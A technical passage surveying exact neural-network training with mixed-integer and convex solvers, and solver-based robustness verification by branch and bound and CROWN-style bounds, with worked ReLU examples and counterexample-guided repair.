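A solver can choose all the layers together if the weights are whole numbers and each hidden unit outputs only +1 or −1. Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith (2020), in *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming*, use weights between $-P$ and $P$. A variable $u$ equals 1 if a hidden unit outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs −1. The next layer needs the product $c=(2u-1)w$, which these linear constraints reproduce exactly:

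$$w-2P(1-u)\le c\le w+2P(1-u),\qquad -w-2Pu\le c\le -w+2Pu.$$

If $u=1$, the first pair forces $c=w$ and the second has no effect. If $u=0$, the second pair forces $c=-w$. The encoding is exact, so a solver that runs to completion proves that no other permitted weights achieve a better value of the chosen objective, meaning the optimality gap is zero.

Few runs finish on realistic amounts of data. The solver needs an on-off variable for each hidden unit on each example, so a network with 16 hidden units needs 4,480 of them for 280 examples and 400,000 for 25,000. The earlier work that Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith build on trained binary networks on 10 to 100 examples within two hours, and a later improvement handled 160 in 24 hours. Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith used up to 280 records from the Adult data set to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with a limit of ten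 hours. Solving times rose steeply beyond 200 records for the two objectives that require a safety margin around each prediction. When they also let the solver remove unnecessary units and gave it 800 records, every run hit the time limit. Most of these runs still reduced the 16 hidden units to two or three, with no clear change in test accuracy.

To save time, the solver stops once training accuracy passes 90%. It then gives no useful proof of optimality, because any network with 90% training accuracy is within ten percentage points of the best possible, however it was trained. A network that classifies every training example correctly has the highest possible accuracy, which needs no solver to prove. The solver's proof adds information only when even the best weights misclassify some training examples.

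Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith split 25,000 records into 250 batches of 100 and solve a separate MILP for each. They average the resulting weights, giving more influence to networks with higher validation accuracy, then narrow the range allowed for each weight around its average and repeat. Test accuracy was 83.8%, against 83.7% for stochastic gradient descent, but training took 18,900 seconds instead of 319. The method also loses the proof of optimality, because an average of 250 optimal networks need not be optimal for the combined data.

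### Exact convex training of two-layer networks

Another approach keeps real-valued weights and ReLUs but allows only one hidden layer. It relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the $n$ training inputs. A hidden unit is on for some rows and off for the others, and a diagonal matrix $D_i$ of ones and zeros can record this pattern. There are finitely many possible patterns, $D_1,\dots,D_P$. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, build on a reformulation by Pilanci and Ergen that gives each pattern its own weights:

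$$\min_{v_i,w_i}\;\ell\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{P}D_iX(v_i-w_i),\,y\Bigr)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{P}\bigl(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\bigr)$$
$$\text{subject to}\quad(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge0,\quad(2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge0.$$

The vectors $v_i$ describe units with positive output weights, and the $w_i$ describe units with negative ones. The constraints ensure that each unit has its assigned pattern, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. With a convex loss the problem is convex, so every local minimum is global. If the network has enough hidden units ($n+1$ always suffice), the minimum equals that of ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights, and a simple formula converts the solution into a network.

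For the two examples $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, one pattern is on only at 1 and another only at −1, and the constraints require $v_1\ge0$ for the first and $v_2\le0$ for the second. Apart from the small effect of the penalty, the solution is $v_1=1$ and $v_2=-1$, which gives the network $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$ and fits both examples. Because each pattern has its own weights from the start, the solver can reach this solution without crossing a loss barrier.

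The number of patterns limits the exact version. For $n$ points, there are at most $2r\,(e(n-1)/r)^r$ patterns, where $r$ is the rank of $X$, roughly the number of independent input features. This bound is 11,239 for 40 points in two dimensions and about $4\times10^{25}$ for 1,000 points with ten independent features.

In practice, Bai and colleagues draw a random sample of patterns and solve the problem only for those. They prove that with enough patterns, one more random pattern is unlikely to lower the loss. For 1,000 examples, about 20,000 patterns are enough to keep the chance of any improvement below 10%, with 90% confidence. They acknowledge that this does not bound the gap to the exact optimum. A rare pattern could still lower the loss substantially. Their largest MNIST test used 24 patterns for 11,809 images, far fewer than the theorem requires, so "global" convergence there means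 convergence to the optimum for those 24 patterns.

There is also an adversarial version, for inputs that may each change by up to $\epsilon$. It requires

$$(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge\epsilon\|v_i\|_1$$

and the same for $w_i$, so that no allowed change to a training input switches any unit on or off. The network's output then varies linearly with the change. For the hinge loss with labels $y_k=\pm1$, the worst-case loss on example $k$ is exactly

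$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-y_kf(x_k)+\epsilon\,\Bigl\|\sum_i d_{ik}(v_i-w_i)\Bigr\|_1\Bigr),$$

where $d_{ik}$ is 1 if pattern $i$ is on for that example and 0 otherwise. The new constraint also excludes networks in which a unit switches within the allowed set, and one of those might be more robust. The optimum is therefore only an upper bound on the lowest worst-case loss that training could reach.

Bai and colleagues tested this on 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, reduced to 147 numbers each, with 36 sampled patterns. The resulting networks were more accurate than those trained with PGD on both unaltered and attacked test images. The worst-case guarantee covers only the training images.

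### Quantised networks and Ising machines

Li and colleagues consider quantised networks, whose weights can take only a few values, with any number of layers. They write each weight in binary digits and use interval limits to bound each unit's input. They then divide that input range into segments and replace the activation function with a straight line on each. This is exact for ReLU if zero is one of the breakpoints, and approximate for smooth functions. They handle the products with linear constraints like those for whole-number weights. The result is a finite problem with many binary variables, and its exact convex form preserves the lowest loss and the networks that achieve it.

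The convex form is still hard to solve. We can describe a mixture of possible settings by the average of each binary variable and of each product of two variables. A quadratic loss is linear in these averages, so some single setting always does at least as well as the best mixture. But the search must be restricted to averages that a mixture can produce, and these depend on all $2^p$ settings of the $p$ variables.

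One method gives part of the search to a coherent Ising machine, an optical device whose coupled elements tend to settle into a low-energy state. The couplings encode a quadratic function of binary variables, and the final state is a candidate for its minimum, though the machine does not prove that it is optimal. An ordinary computer enforces the constraints and calls the machine repeatedly. The method's convergence theorem assumes sufficiently accurate answers. A machine can provide these if, for example, each search has at least some fixed probability of finding the true minimum and is repeated often enough.

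The number of binary variables grows in proportion to the number of training examples. A decomposed version treats each example separately, with its own copy of the weights, and then makes the copies agree, but in practice it compares only their averages and pairwise products. The optimum of this practical version is a lower bound on the best training loss, so the best real network may have a higher loss.

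The main test was to distinguish coats from sandals in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. The Ising-trained network reached 94.95% test accuracy with weights that Li and colleagues describe as 1.1-bit. At 32 bits per weight, it would occupy 44 bytes, enough for 11 numbers. Two gradient-based methods for low-precision weights reached 93.90% and 94.74%, and the full-precision network reached 97.10%. Rounding a separately trained network to 2 bits gave up to 96.70%. Moving one pair of breakpoints in the activation function raised the Ising-trained network's accuracy from 94.95% to as much as 98.70%, far more than its 0.21-point lead over the better gradient-based method.

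Tests with three classes gave 92.50% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. The reported training accuracies of 92.31% and 96.15% match 24 and 25 correct answers out of 26, so the training set may have been very small. Six of the seven authors work for Beijing QBoson Quantum Technology, which develops coherent Ising machines and has a commercial interest in the result.

### Does a lower training loss help?

A proof of low training loss is useful only if the loss measures something that matters beyond the training set. Two experiments compare the training result with test accuracy. Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith trained a network on 100 MNIST images to recognize the ten digits. Bai and colleagues trained one on 11,809 images to distinguish 2s from 8s. "Splitting method" in the table is Bai and colleagues' faster algorithm for the convex problem. They stopped the algorithm early.

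| Task and objective | Method | Training result | Test accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, number correct | MILP | 97.8% correct | 31.3% | 2,855 |
| Ten digits, hinge loss with margin | MILP | 100% correct | 51.1% | 1,852 |
| Ten digits, hinge loss | gradient descent | 70.0% correct | 43.1% | 999 |
| 2 or 8, squared loss | convex solver | loss 1.146 | 70.99% | 14,879 |
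| 2 or 8, squared loss | splitting method | loss 223.2 | 98.90% | 802 |
| 2 or 8, squared loss | gradient descent | loss 422.4 | 98.86% | 74 |
| 2 or 8, cross-entropy | convex solver | loss 1.007 | 98.21% | 14,217 |
| 2 or 8, cross-entropy | splitting method | loss 310.3 | 98.89% | 556 |
| 2 or 8, cross-entropy | gradient descent | loss 437.6 | 98.91% | 62 |

With squared loss, the convex solver reached a training loss less than a three-hundredth of gradient descent's, but its test accuracy was almost 28 points lower. Bai and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a similar reduction in training loss lowered test accuracy by only 0.7 points. The ten-digit results also depend on the objective. Two MILP networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, but the one required to leave a margin was 20 points more accurate on new images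 and also beat gradient descent. A solver optimizes only what the objective specifies, so if an answer counts as correct however narrowly the right class wins, many of the answers will be barely correct.

The amount of data matters too. Li and colleagues give a bound for quantised networks that separates its effect from the solver's. Let $b$ be the total number of bits in the weights, and suppose the loss on any example lies between 0 and 1. If the number of independent training examples satisfies

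$$N\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\Bigl(b\log2+\log\frac2\delta\Bigr),$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained network's expected loss on new examples exceeds the lowest possible by at most $\varepsilon$ plus the optimality gap. A solver can reduce the gap, but only more data or fewer bits can reduce $\varepsilon$.

For 11 weights of 2 bits each, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 3,800 examples are enough. A network with 16 hidden units that takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input has 12,544 weights in its first layer alone. Even at one bit per weight, the bound gives 1.7 million examples, while the MILP runs used 100. The bound is conservative because it covers every possible data distribution, and the margin-based MILP did beat gradient descent with those 100 images. But that result was measured on a test set, and no one could have predicted it from the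 proof of optimality.

Exact training therefore makes most sense for very small networks with plenty of data for their size, and with an objective that rewards margins or penalises large weights. It also suits problems where the training set contains every case that matters, such as replacing a finite table of control decisions with a compact network, because the network then never has to handle an unseen case. A proven minimum can also prevent needless training. If the best possible loss is 0.29 and gradient descent has reached 0.30, longer training can lower the loss by at most 0.01, and better results need more data, a larger network or a different objective.

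Apart from the convex adversarial version, none of these methods limits the loss on altered inputs.

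## Computing the exact worst case with a solver

A solver can hold the weights fixed and search over the inputs to limit the loss on altered inputs. This removes the products of unknowns that complicated training. Only the ReLUs are non-linear, and each has two linear pieces.

### From a robustness claim to the sign of one number

Let $f_j(x)$ be the network's score for class $j$, and let $y$ be the correct class for the input $x$. The network is locally robust at $x$ if the correct class keeps the highest score throughout the allowed set:

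$$\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon\;\Longrightarrow\;f_y(x')>f_j(x')\quad\text{for all }x'\text{ and every }j\ne y$$

As De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) explain in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, a verifier can settle this by bounding the smallest margin between the correct class and any rival:

$$m^\star=\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{j\ne y}\bigl(f_y(x')-f_j(x')\bigr)$$

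If $m^\star$ is positive, the network is robust at $x$. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) builds the margin into the network by adding a final layer with weight 1 on the correct score and −1 on a rival's. The solver then only has to minimise a single output. A classifier for ten digits needs nine such minimisations, or one if extra units compute the smallest margin. Other linear requirements work the same way. To check that $g(x)$ never exceeds 1.2, for example, the solver minimises $1.2-g(x)$.

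The smallest margin $m^\star$ determines whether the decision can change. With two classes, it also determines the worst-case loss, because the logistic loss depends only on the margin. With $K>2$ classes, the cross-entropy loss depends on all the rivals' scores, so $m^\star$ only bounds the worst-case loss between $\log(1+e^{-m^\star})$ and $\log(1+(K-1)e^{-m^\star})$. For ten classes and $m^\star=0$, these bounds are 0.69 and 2.30.

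### One ReLU as four inequalities

Write $z$ for the input to a ReLU and $h=\max(0,z)$ for its output. Suppose $z$ provably stays between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$. A variable $a$, equal to 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, then turns the ReLU into linear constraints:

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le Ua,\qquad h\le z-L(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

With $a=1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $h=z$, and the first then requires $z\ge0$. With $a=0$, the first and third force $h=0$, and the second then requires $z\le0$. The remaining inequality has no effect in either case. Stable units need no on-off variable because the solver can use $h=z$ if $L\ge0$ and $h=0$ if $U\le0$, as *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) explains.

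Tight limits matter because a MILP solver usually begins by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. That leaves a linear program, which is much easier to solve. The third and fourth inequalities then allow $h$ to rise to

$$h\le\frac{U(z-L)}{U-L}$$

Together with $h\ge0$ and $h\ge z$, this line encloses a triangle in the plane of $z$ and $h$, which gives the triangle relaxation its name. Two sides of the triangle follow the ReLU, and the third joins its values at $z=L$ and $z=U$. The error is largest at $z=0$, where the relaxation allows an output of $-LU/(U-L)$ although the true output is zero. This error is 0.5 for limits of −1 and 1, and 5 for limits of −10 and 10.

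Limits that are too narrow are worse, because they exclude values the network can produce and can lead the solver to "prove" something false. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) tightened their limits in three rounds for networks that set the output of power stations. They started with interval limits, then minimised and maximised each unit's value in the relaxed problem, and finally did the same in the full MILP. The solver found violations of the grid's constraints up to ten times as large as those in the data.

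However, Venzke and colleagues also treated a unit as permanently on or off if it stayed in that state for every training and test example. Such a unit could still switch on other inputs, so their worst cases are exact only if none of these units switches anywhere in the allowed set.

### The exact maximum of the two-peak function

Gradient searches often missed the higher peak of

$$g(x)=\max(0,-x)+3\max(0,x-0.5),\qquad -1\le x\le1.$$

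The inputs to its two units range from −1 to 1 and from −1.5 to 0.5, so the solver maximises $h_1+3h_2$ subject to

$$h_1\ge0,\quad h_1\ge-x,\quad h_1\le a_1,\quad h_1\le-x+(1-a_1),$$
$$h_2\ge0,\quad h_2\ge x-0.5,\quad h_2\le0.5a_2,\quad h_2\le x-0.5+1.5(1-a_2).$$

The two on-off variables give four cases:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Possible inputs | $g(x)$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | none, since $x\le0$ contradicts $x\ge0.5$ | – | – |
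| on | off | $-1\le x\le0$ | $-x$ | 1 at $x=-1$ |
| off | on | $0.5\le x\le1$ | $3x-1.5$ | 1.5 at $x=1$ |
| off | off | $0\le x\le0.5$ | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is therefore 1.5 at $x=1$. If the second term were the narrow peak $150\max(0,x-0.99)$, the solver would still have only four cases to check.

The solver's answer can also be checked independently for a small network with one hidden layer. With a single input, the maximum must lie at an end of the interval or at a point where a unit switches on or off. For $g$, those points are −1, 0, 0.5 and 1, with values 1, 0, 0 and 1.5. *Random Parameter Noise* applies the same idea to networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs, each with 8,436 candidate points. On 44 networks, the results differed from the MILP solver's by less than $10^{-14}$.

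### When the triangle relaxation is enough

For $g$, the relaxation finds the maximum without considering any cases. The upper sides of the two triangles give

$$h_1\le\frac{1-x}{2},\qquad h_2\le\frac{x+1}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad g(x)\le\frac{1-x}{2}+\frac{3(x+1)}{4}=1.25+0.25x.$$

This bound is largest at $x=1$, where it equals 1.5. Because both output weights are positive, the maximum depends only on the upper sides of the triangles. Their weighted sum is a straight line, so it is highest at an end of the interval. With a single input, each unit reaches its limits $L$ and $U$ at the two ends, where the triangle has no error.

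The relaxation also gives the exact maximum of the sum of ten copies of $g$, each with its own input. The ten bounds add up to 15, which random gradient searches almost always miss.

This argument can fail when the output weights have mixed signs. Suppose two units both compute $\max(0,x)$ on $[-1,1]$ and have output weights 1 and −2. The true output is $-\max(0,x)$, which never exceeds 0. The relaxation can set the first unit to 0.5 and the second to 0 at $x=0$, so its upper bound is 0.5.

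The triangle relaxation of even a single unit can be loose when the unit has several inputs. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give the example $h=\max(0,x_1+x_2-1.5)$ with both inputs between 0 and 1. At $(1,0)$ the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows values up to 0.25. Adding the inequality $h\le0.5x_2$ removes this error. Adding such inequalities as needed made the solver orders of magnitude faster on some MNIST verification problems. But Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, caution that using the tightest relaxation of every unit does not give the tightest relaxation of the whole network.

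### Branch and bound

The two-unit network $f(x)=1-0.1h_1-0.1h_2$, with $h_1=\max(0,x_1+6x_2)$ and $h_2=\max(0,x_1-6x_2)$, is an example where the relaxation is slightly too loose. The allowed inputs are $3.5\le x_1\le4.5$ and $|x_2|\le0.8$, and the output must stay positive. Each unit's input ranges from −1.3 to 9.3, so both units are unstable. Interval limits give a lower bound of −0.86 on the output, and the triangle relaxation gives −0.02. Neither proves the requirement, so the verifier splits the problem according to whether unit 1 is on.

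| Subproblem | Lower bound on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No split | −0.02 | undecided |
| Unit 1 off | 0.07 | proved |
| Unit 1 on | −0.02 | undecided |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 off | 0.07 | proved |
| Both units on | 0.10 | proved |

The first split settles only the case in which unit 1 is off. After the second split, every remaining subproblem has a positive bound, and together the subproblems cover all allowed inputs, which completes the proof.

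Throughout the search, the verifier keeps a lower and an upper bound on the minimum output. The lower bound is the smallest lower bound among the subproblems it has not split further. The upper bound is the lowest output at any input tried so far, such as 0.07 at $(4.5,0.8)$. The verifier can discard any subproblem whose lower bound exceeds this upper bound, because that subproblem cannot contain the minimum. If only the sign matters, it can also discard every subproblem with a positive lower bound, and stop as soon as any input gives a negative output.

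The algorithm must take the smallest bound. The pseudocode in *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) takes the largest instead. In the example, it would report a lower bound of 0.07 after the first split, while the case with unit 1 on was still undecided. The conclusion would happen to be right here, but the same rule could certify a network that has a counterexample in the undecided case.

### Cheap bounds on many subproblems

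The bounds in the table come from small linear programs. On a large network, solving a linear program for every unit takes too long, so most verifiers use faster methods, according to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025).

CROWN bounds each unstable ReLU with one line above and one below. The upper line is the top of the triangle, and the lower line gives $h\ge\alpha z$ with $0\le\alpha\le1$. Combining these lines layer by layer gives a linear function of the input that never exceeds the network's output. Its minimum over a box is easy to compute, because each input can be set separately to whichever end of its range gives the lower value.

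A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient steps to raise the bound. Every permitted slope gives a valid bound, so getting stuck only leaves the bound looser than it could be, whereas an attack that gets stuck can miss a counterexample.

Splitting a unit does not automatically tighten these bounds. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, the method bounds each unit separately and cannot pass on the information that a particular unit is now on. β-CROWN, a further extension, adds this information through a multiplier. In the subproblem where $z\ge0$, any $\beta\ge0$ satisfies

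$$f(x')\ge f(x')-\beta z(x'),$$

so a lower bound on the right-hand side is also valid for $f$. The verifier chooses $\beta$ by gradient steps as well. All these calculations suit graphics processors (GPUs), which can handle tens of thousands of subproblems at once, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports.

Without splitting, the fast bounds soon become useless as the allowed changes grow. Li, Kazi and colleagues compared them with exact minima on ten MNIST images. For changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, CROWN's bound was off by 0.47 on average. For changes of up to 0.1, CROWN's bound was off by 42.7 and α-CROWN's by 35.5.

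The verifier can split the range of an input instead of a ReLU. Ladner and colleagues describe one competition entry, PyRAT, that splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones. When an image has hundreds of pixels, halving the range of one pixel usually changes little, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes splitting ReLUs as far more efficient in high dimensions. Either way, the choice of split greatly affects the running time.

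The order in which the verifier visits subproblems matters mainly when the requirement is false, because it can then stop at the first counterexample, whereas proving a true requirement means settling every subproblem. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts with the subproblems it estimates are most likely to contain a counterexample, based on their bounds and on how many splits produced them. The method was up to 25 times faster on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10, with the largest gains on false requirements.

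### Attacks inside the verifier

Bounds that are quick to compute rarely produce a counterexample on their own, so verifiers also run attacks. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban describe an algorithm that searches each subproblem for a counterexample before bounding it. Other tools either finish the attack before starting a proof or run the two in parallel.

A local solver can sometimes do better than PGD. Li, Kazi and colleagues write each unstable ReLU as

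$$z=p-q,\qquad h=p,\qquad p,q\ge0,\qquad pq=0,$$

which is exact and needs no on-off variable. Since at least one of $p$ and $q$ must be zero, $p$ equals $\max(0,z)$. A standard non-linear solver then looks for a low output. It may stop at a local minimum, but whatever input it finds gives a valid upper bound on the true minimum. On 100 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.03, these bounds were on average 0.003 above the true minimum, against 0.204 for PGD. PGD needed only about 0.002 seconds per image, however, so it remains a sensible first attempt.

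### Which solver for which network

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical reasoning about on-off choices with linear arithmetic. They fix some units as on or off, check whether the linear constraints can still hold, and use any contradiction to rule out other combinations. For $g$, such a solver can derive that the two units are never on together and apply that rule for the rest of the search. Marabou and NeuralSAT are examples. The approach suits small networks with requirements that combine many logical conditions. Bunel and colleagues show that earlier SMT verifiers were a form of branch and bound, with their own ways of splitting and bounding.

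General MILP solvers such as Gurobi offer strong linear relaxations and accept additional linear constraints and whole-number inputs, which is convenient for tabular data with categories such as occupation. Vidal and Ferry put the practical limit for MILP formulations at a few thousand ReLUs, but the number of unstable units on the input set matters more than the total. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Li, Kazi and colleagues, MILP running times rose steeply above about 120 on-off variables, and many runs hit the 2,500-second limit. Their local solver was typically about a hundred times faster in that range, but it finds only an upper bound, so it cannot prove a network safe.

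GPU branch and bound usually works better for larger image networks, where examining many subproblems quickly helps more than bounding each one tightly. Its best-known implementation is α,β-CROWN, which combines the two refinements of CROWN. It can be slower on very small networks. *FocusBranch* (2026) tested it in place of Gurobi on the smallest network in the benchmark, with an attacker who could change any three pixels, and it took ten times as long on average.

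The methods also work well together. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) found that Marabou and a full MILP were not competitive on complex problems, even with small networks. But a hybrid that ran α,β-CROWN and then a partial MILP, with on-off variables only for selected ReLUs, verified more images than α,β-CROWN alone did with a 2,000-second limit. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN switches to a MILP formulation for smaller networks. NeuralSAT combines SMT reasoning with approximate bounds.

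### What a stopped solver has proved

Suppose a solver working on $g$ stops after trying $x=-1$ and computing the triangle bound. It has found an input with $g(x)=1$ and proved that $g$ never exceeds 1.5, so the maximum lies between 1 and 1.5. This proves that $g$ never exceeds 1.6 and that it exceeds 0.9 for some input, but leaves the requirement of 1.2 undecided. Because the bounds differ by 0.5, the value found so far is at most 0.5 below the true maximum.

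More time can narrow this distance by finding a worse input or by tightening the proven bound. Li, Kazi and colleagues tracked the progress on one difficult CIFAR-10 image, which took the MILP solver more than 2,000 seconds. Their local solver found an input close to the worst case early on, and most of the later progress came from tightening the bound. A solver that is stopped early may therefore have already found the worst input, or one nearly as bad, without having proved it.

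Bounds on the lowest output also bound the worst-case loss. In the two-unit example, a solver that stopped after the first split would have proved that the lowest output is between −0.02 and 0.07. If the correct answer is "yes" throughout the allowed set, the worst-case logistic loss is therefore between 0.66 and 0.70. A training step could use the gradient at $(4.5,0.8)$, where the loss is about 0.66, and no allowed input would have a loss more than about 0.04 higher.

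## Putting the solver inside the training loop

If a solver can find the worst input for fixed weights, training can use that input to improve the weights. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network on the data in the usual way.
2. Hold the weights fixed while the solver searches the allowed inputs for the worst violation of the requirement.
3. If the solver proves that no violation exists, stop.
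4. Otherwise, change the weights to reduce the violation at the input that the solver found, and go back to step 2.

Take the two-peak function again, but let a trainable weight $w$ set the height of the right-hand peak:

$$g(x)=\max(0,-x)+w\max(0,x-0.5),\qquad -1\le x\le1$$

The output must never exceed 1.2. Training starts from $w=3$ with a step size of 1. The solver returns $x=1$, where the output is $0.5w$ and its derivative with respect to $w$ is 0.5, so each update lowers $w$ by 0.5.

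| Weight $w$ | Worst input | Worst output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | violation, so update |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 | violation, so update |
| 2 | −1 and 1 | 1.0 | requirement proved, so stop |

A gradient attack that always starts at −0.1 would again return $x=-1$. The output there does not depend on $w$, so training would leave $w$ at 3.

### Why the gradient at the worst input works

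Let $v(\theta,x)$ be the loss, or the size of the violation, at the input $x$ when the weights are $\theta$. The aim is to lower the worst case $V(\theta)=\max_{x\in C}v(\theta,x)$. The worst input can move when the weights change, so the gradient of $V$ might seem to need a term for that movement. Danskin's theorem shows that it does not. If $C$ is closed and bounded, and $v$ and its gradient in $\theta$ vary continuously with both $\theta$ and $x$, then the rate at which $V$ changes when the weights move in a direction $d$ is

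$$V'(\theta;d)=\max_{x\in X^\star(\theta)}\nabla_\theta v(\theta,x)\cdot d,$$

where $X^\star(\theta)$ contains every input that attains the maximum. With a single worst input $x^\star$, this reduces to the ordinary gradient at $x^\star$. Unless that gradient is zero, a small enough step against it lowers the worst case.

This holds because the old worst input is still allowed after the weights change, so the new worst-case loss is at least the new loss at $x^\star$. It also cannot be much higher, because after a small change only inputs near $x^\star$ can have a higher loss than $x^\star$, and their losses change with the weights in almost the same way. For $g$ at $w=3$, the derivative is 0.5, so lowering $w$ by 0.5 should lower the worst output by 0.25, which is what happened.

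### Ties, switching points and early stops

When several inputs tie for the worst, a step that improves one can make another worse. Suppose the two peaks share the weight $w$:

$$g(x)=(3-w)\max(0,-x)+w\max(0,x-0.5)$$

The left peak has height $3-w$ and the right peak has height $0.5w$, so both equal 1 at $w=2$. If the solver returns $x=1$, the update lowers $w$ to 1.5 and the left peak rises to 1.5. If it returns $x=-1$, the update raises $w$ to 3 and the right peak rises to 1.5. With a limit of 1.2, the loop would already have stopped at $w=2$, where the worst output is 1. A limit of 0.9 is unattainable because no value of $w$ gives a worst output below 1, but the loop would run forever without reporting this, since each solver call checks only one value of $w$.

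At other ties, better weights exist. If the two peaks have separate weights, a step based on both inputs lowers both peaks, while a step based on only one input leaves the worst output at 1.

ReLU networks can also break the theorem's assumption of a continuous gradient. Consider

$$h(x)=x-2\max(0,x-b),\qquad 0\le x\le1,$$

with a trainable $b$ between 0 and 1. The output rises until $x=b$ and then falls, so the worst output is $b$ and its derivative with respect to $b$ is 1. But the worst input lies exactly where the ReLU switches on. Training software that takes the ReLU's slope at zero to be 0 computes a derivative of 0 there, and training stalls. If the software takes the slope to be 1, it computes a derivative of 2.

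Weights in the last layer avoid this difficulty, because the output for any given input is linear in them. The worst output is then a maximum of linear functions, which is convex, so every local minimum is global.

A solver that stops early may return an input that is not the worst. If it stops on the original $g$ with an output of 1 at $x=-1$ and a proven bound of 1.5, the update is zero, as with the failed attack. The gap between the output found and the proven bound limits the harm when only last-layer weights change. In that case, with suitably shrinking steps, training can bring the worst output to no more than the solver's largest remaining gap above its lowest possible value. For $g$, the worst output stays the full 0.5 above that value, at 1.5 instead of 1.0.

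### Collecting counterexamples

Many methods keep every counterexample and retrain the network on all of them. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, describe the retraining step after $N$ counterexamples as

$$\min_\theta J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s\bigl(f_\theta(x_i)\bigr)\ge0\quad\text{for }i=1,\dots,N.$$

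Here $J$ is the ordinary training loss or the size of the change to the network, and $s$ is non-negative exactly when an output meets the requirement. For the original $g$, let $J=(w-3)^2$. The counterexample $x=1$ gives the condition $0.5w\le1.2$, and the smallest change that satisfies it is $w=2.4$. The solver then proves that the output never exceeds 1.2. The gradient steps lowered $w$ to 2, which was further than necessary.

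If this loop ends and every retraining step finds the true minimum, the final weights have the lowest $J$ of any weights that meet the full requirement. This is because they minimise $J$ under $N$ conditions that all such weights also meet. Gradient training does not guarantee a true minimum, and if the last step finds only a local minimum, the result is only a local minimum of the full problem.

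A counterexample shows that an output is wrong, but it may not show what the output should be. For a slightly altered image, the original label is still correct. In other cases, the trainer needs a substitute for the label. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty to the loss. If an output is 20 but should be below 10, the penalty $\max(f(x)-10,0)$ pushes it down until it reaches 10. *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, 2024) computes the nearest permitted output and uses it as the label.

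Ouroboros trains small networks for use inside computer systems. One such network predicts where a database stores a record, and its prediction must be within a fixed distance of the true position, even for keys that are not in the database. The verifier returns several counterexamples from different parts of the input space, and Ouroboros samples more training points around them. The table compares Ouroboros with ordinary training and with a simpler loop that adds only the counterexamples to the training data.

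| Network's task | Ordinary training (seconds) | Simple loop (seconds) | Ouroboros (seconds) | Test accuracy, ordinary → verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 34 | 47 | 47 | – |
| Memory lifetime | 5 | 175 | 25 | 86.0% → 87.6% |
| Size of query result | 19 | 114 | 43 | 88.9% → 88.0% |
| Storage delay | 3 | 90 | 47 | 96.1% → 97.7% |
| Set membership | 1 | over 600 | 474 | 99.9% → 99.5% |

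Accuracy barely dropped, and every network finished within eight minutes. But these networks have at most 13 inputs, and the requirement for the set-membership network allows a false-positive rate of up to 2.5%. Wei and colleagues give the small number of inputs as one reason for adding counterexamples instead of a penalty built from provable bounds. In their one direct comparison, on a larger database index, adding counterexamples produced a verified network in 4 hours, while training with the penalty had not finished after 24.

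Zavatteri and colleagues tested their method on a network that rates how suitable eight actions are for a household robot. One requirement was that mopping must be the least suitable action whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. Each round produced up to 50 counterexamples. The method corrected them, sampled 20 more points around each, and kept the samples that met the requirement. It then trained a new network from random weights on the enlarged data set. All 15 combinations of architecture and learning rate led to a certified network, after 16 to 65 rounds. Test loss ranged from 0.059 to 0.066 before and from 0.061 to 0.067 afterwards. Some change was unavoidable because 1.5% of the original data violated the requirement.

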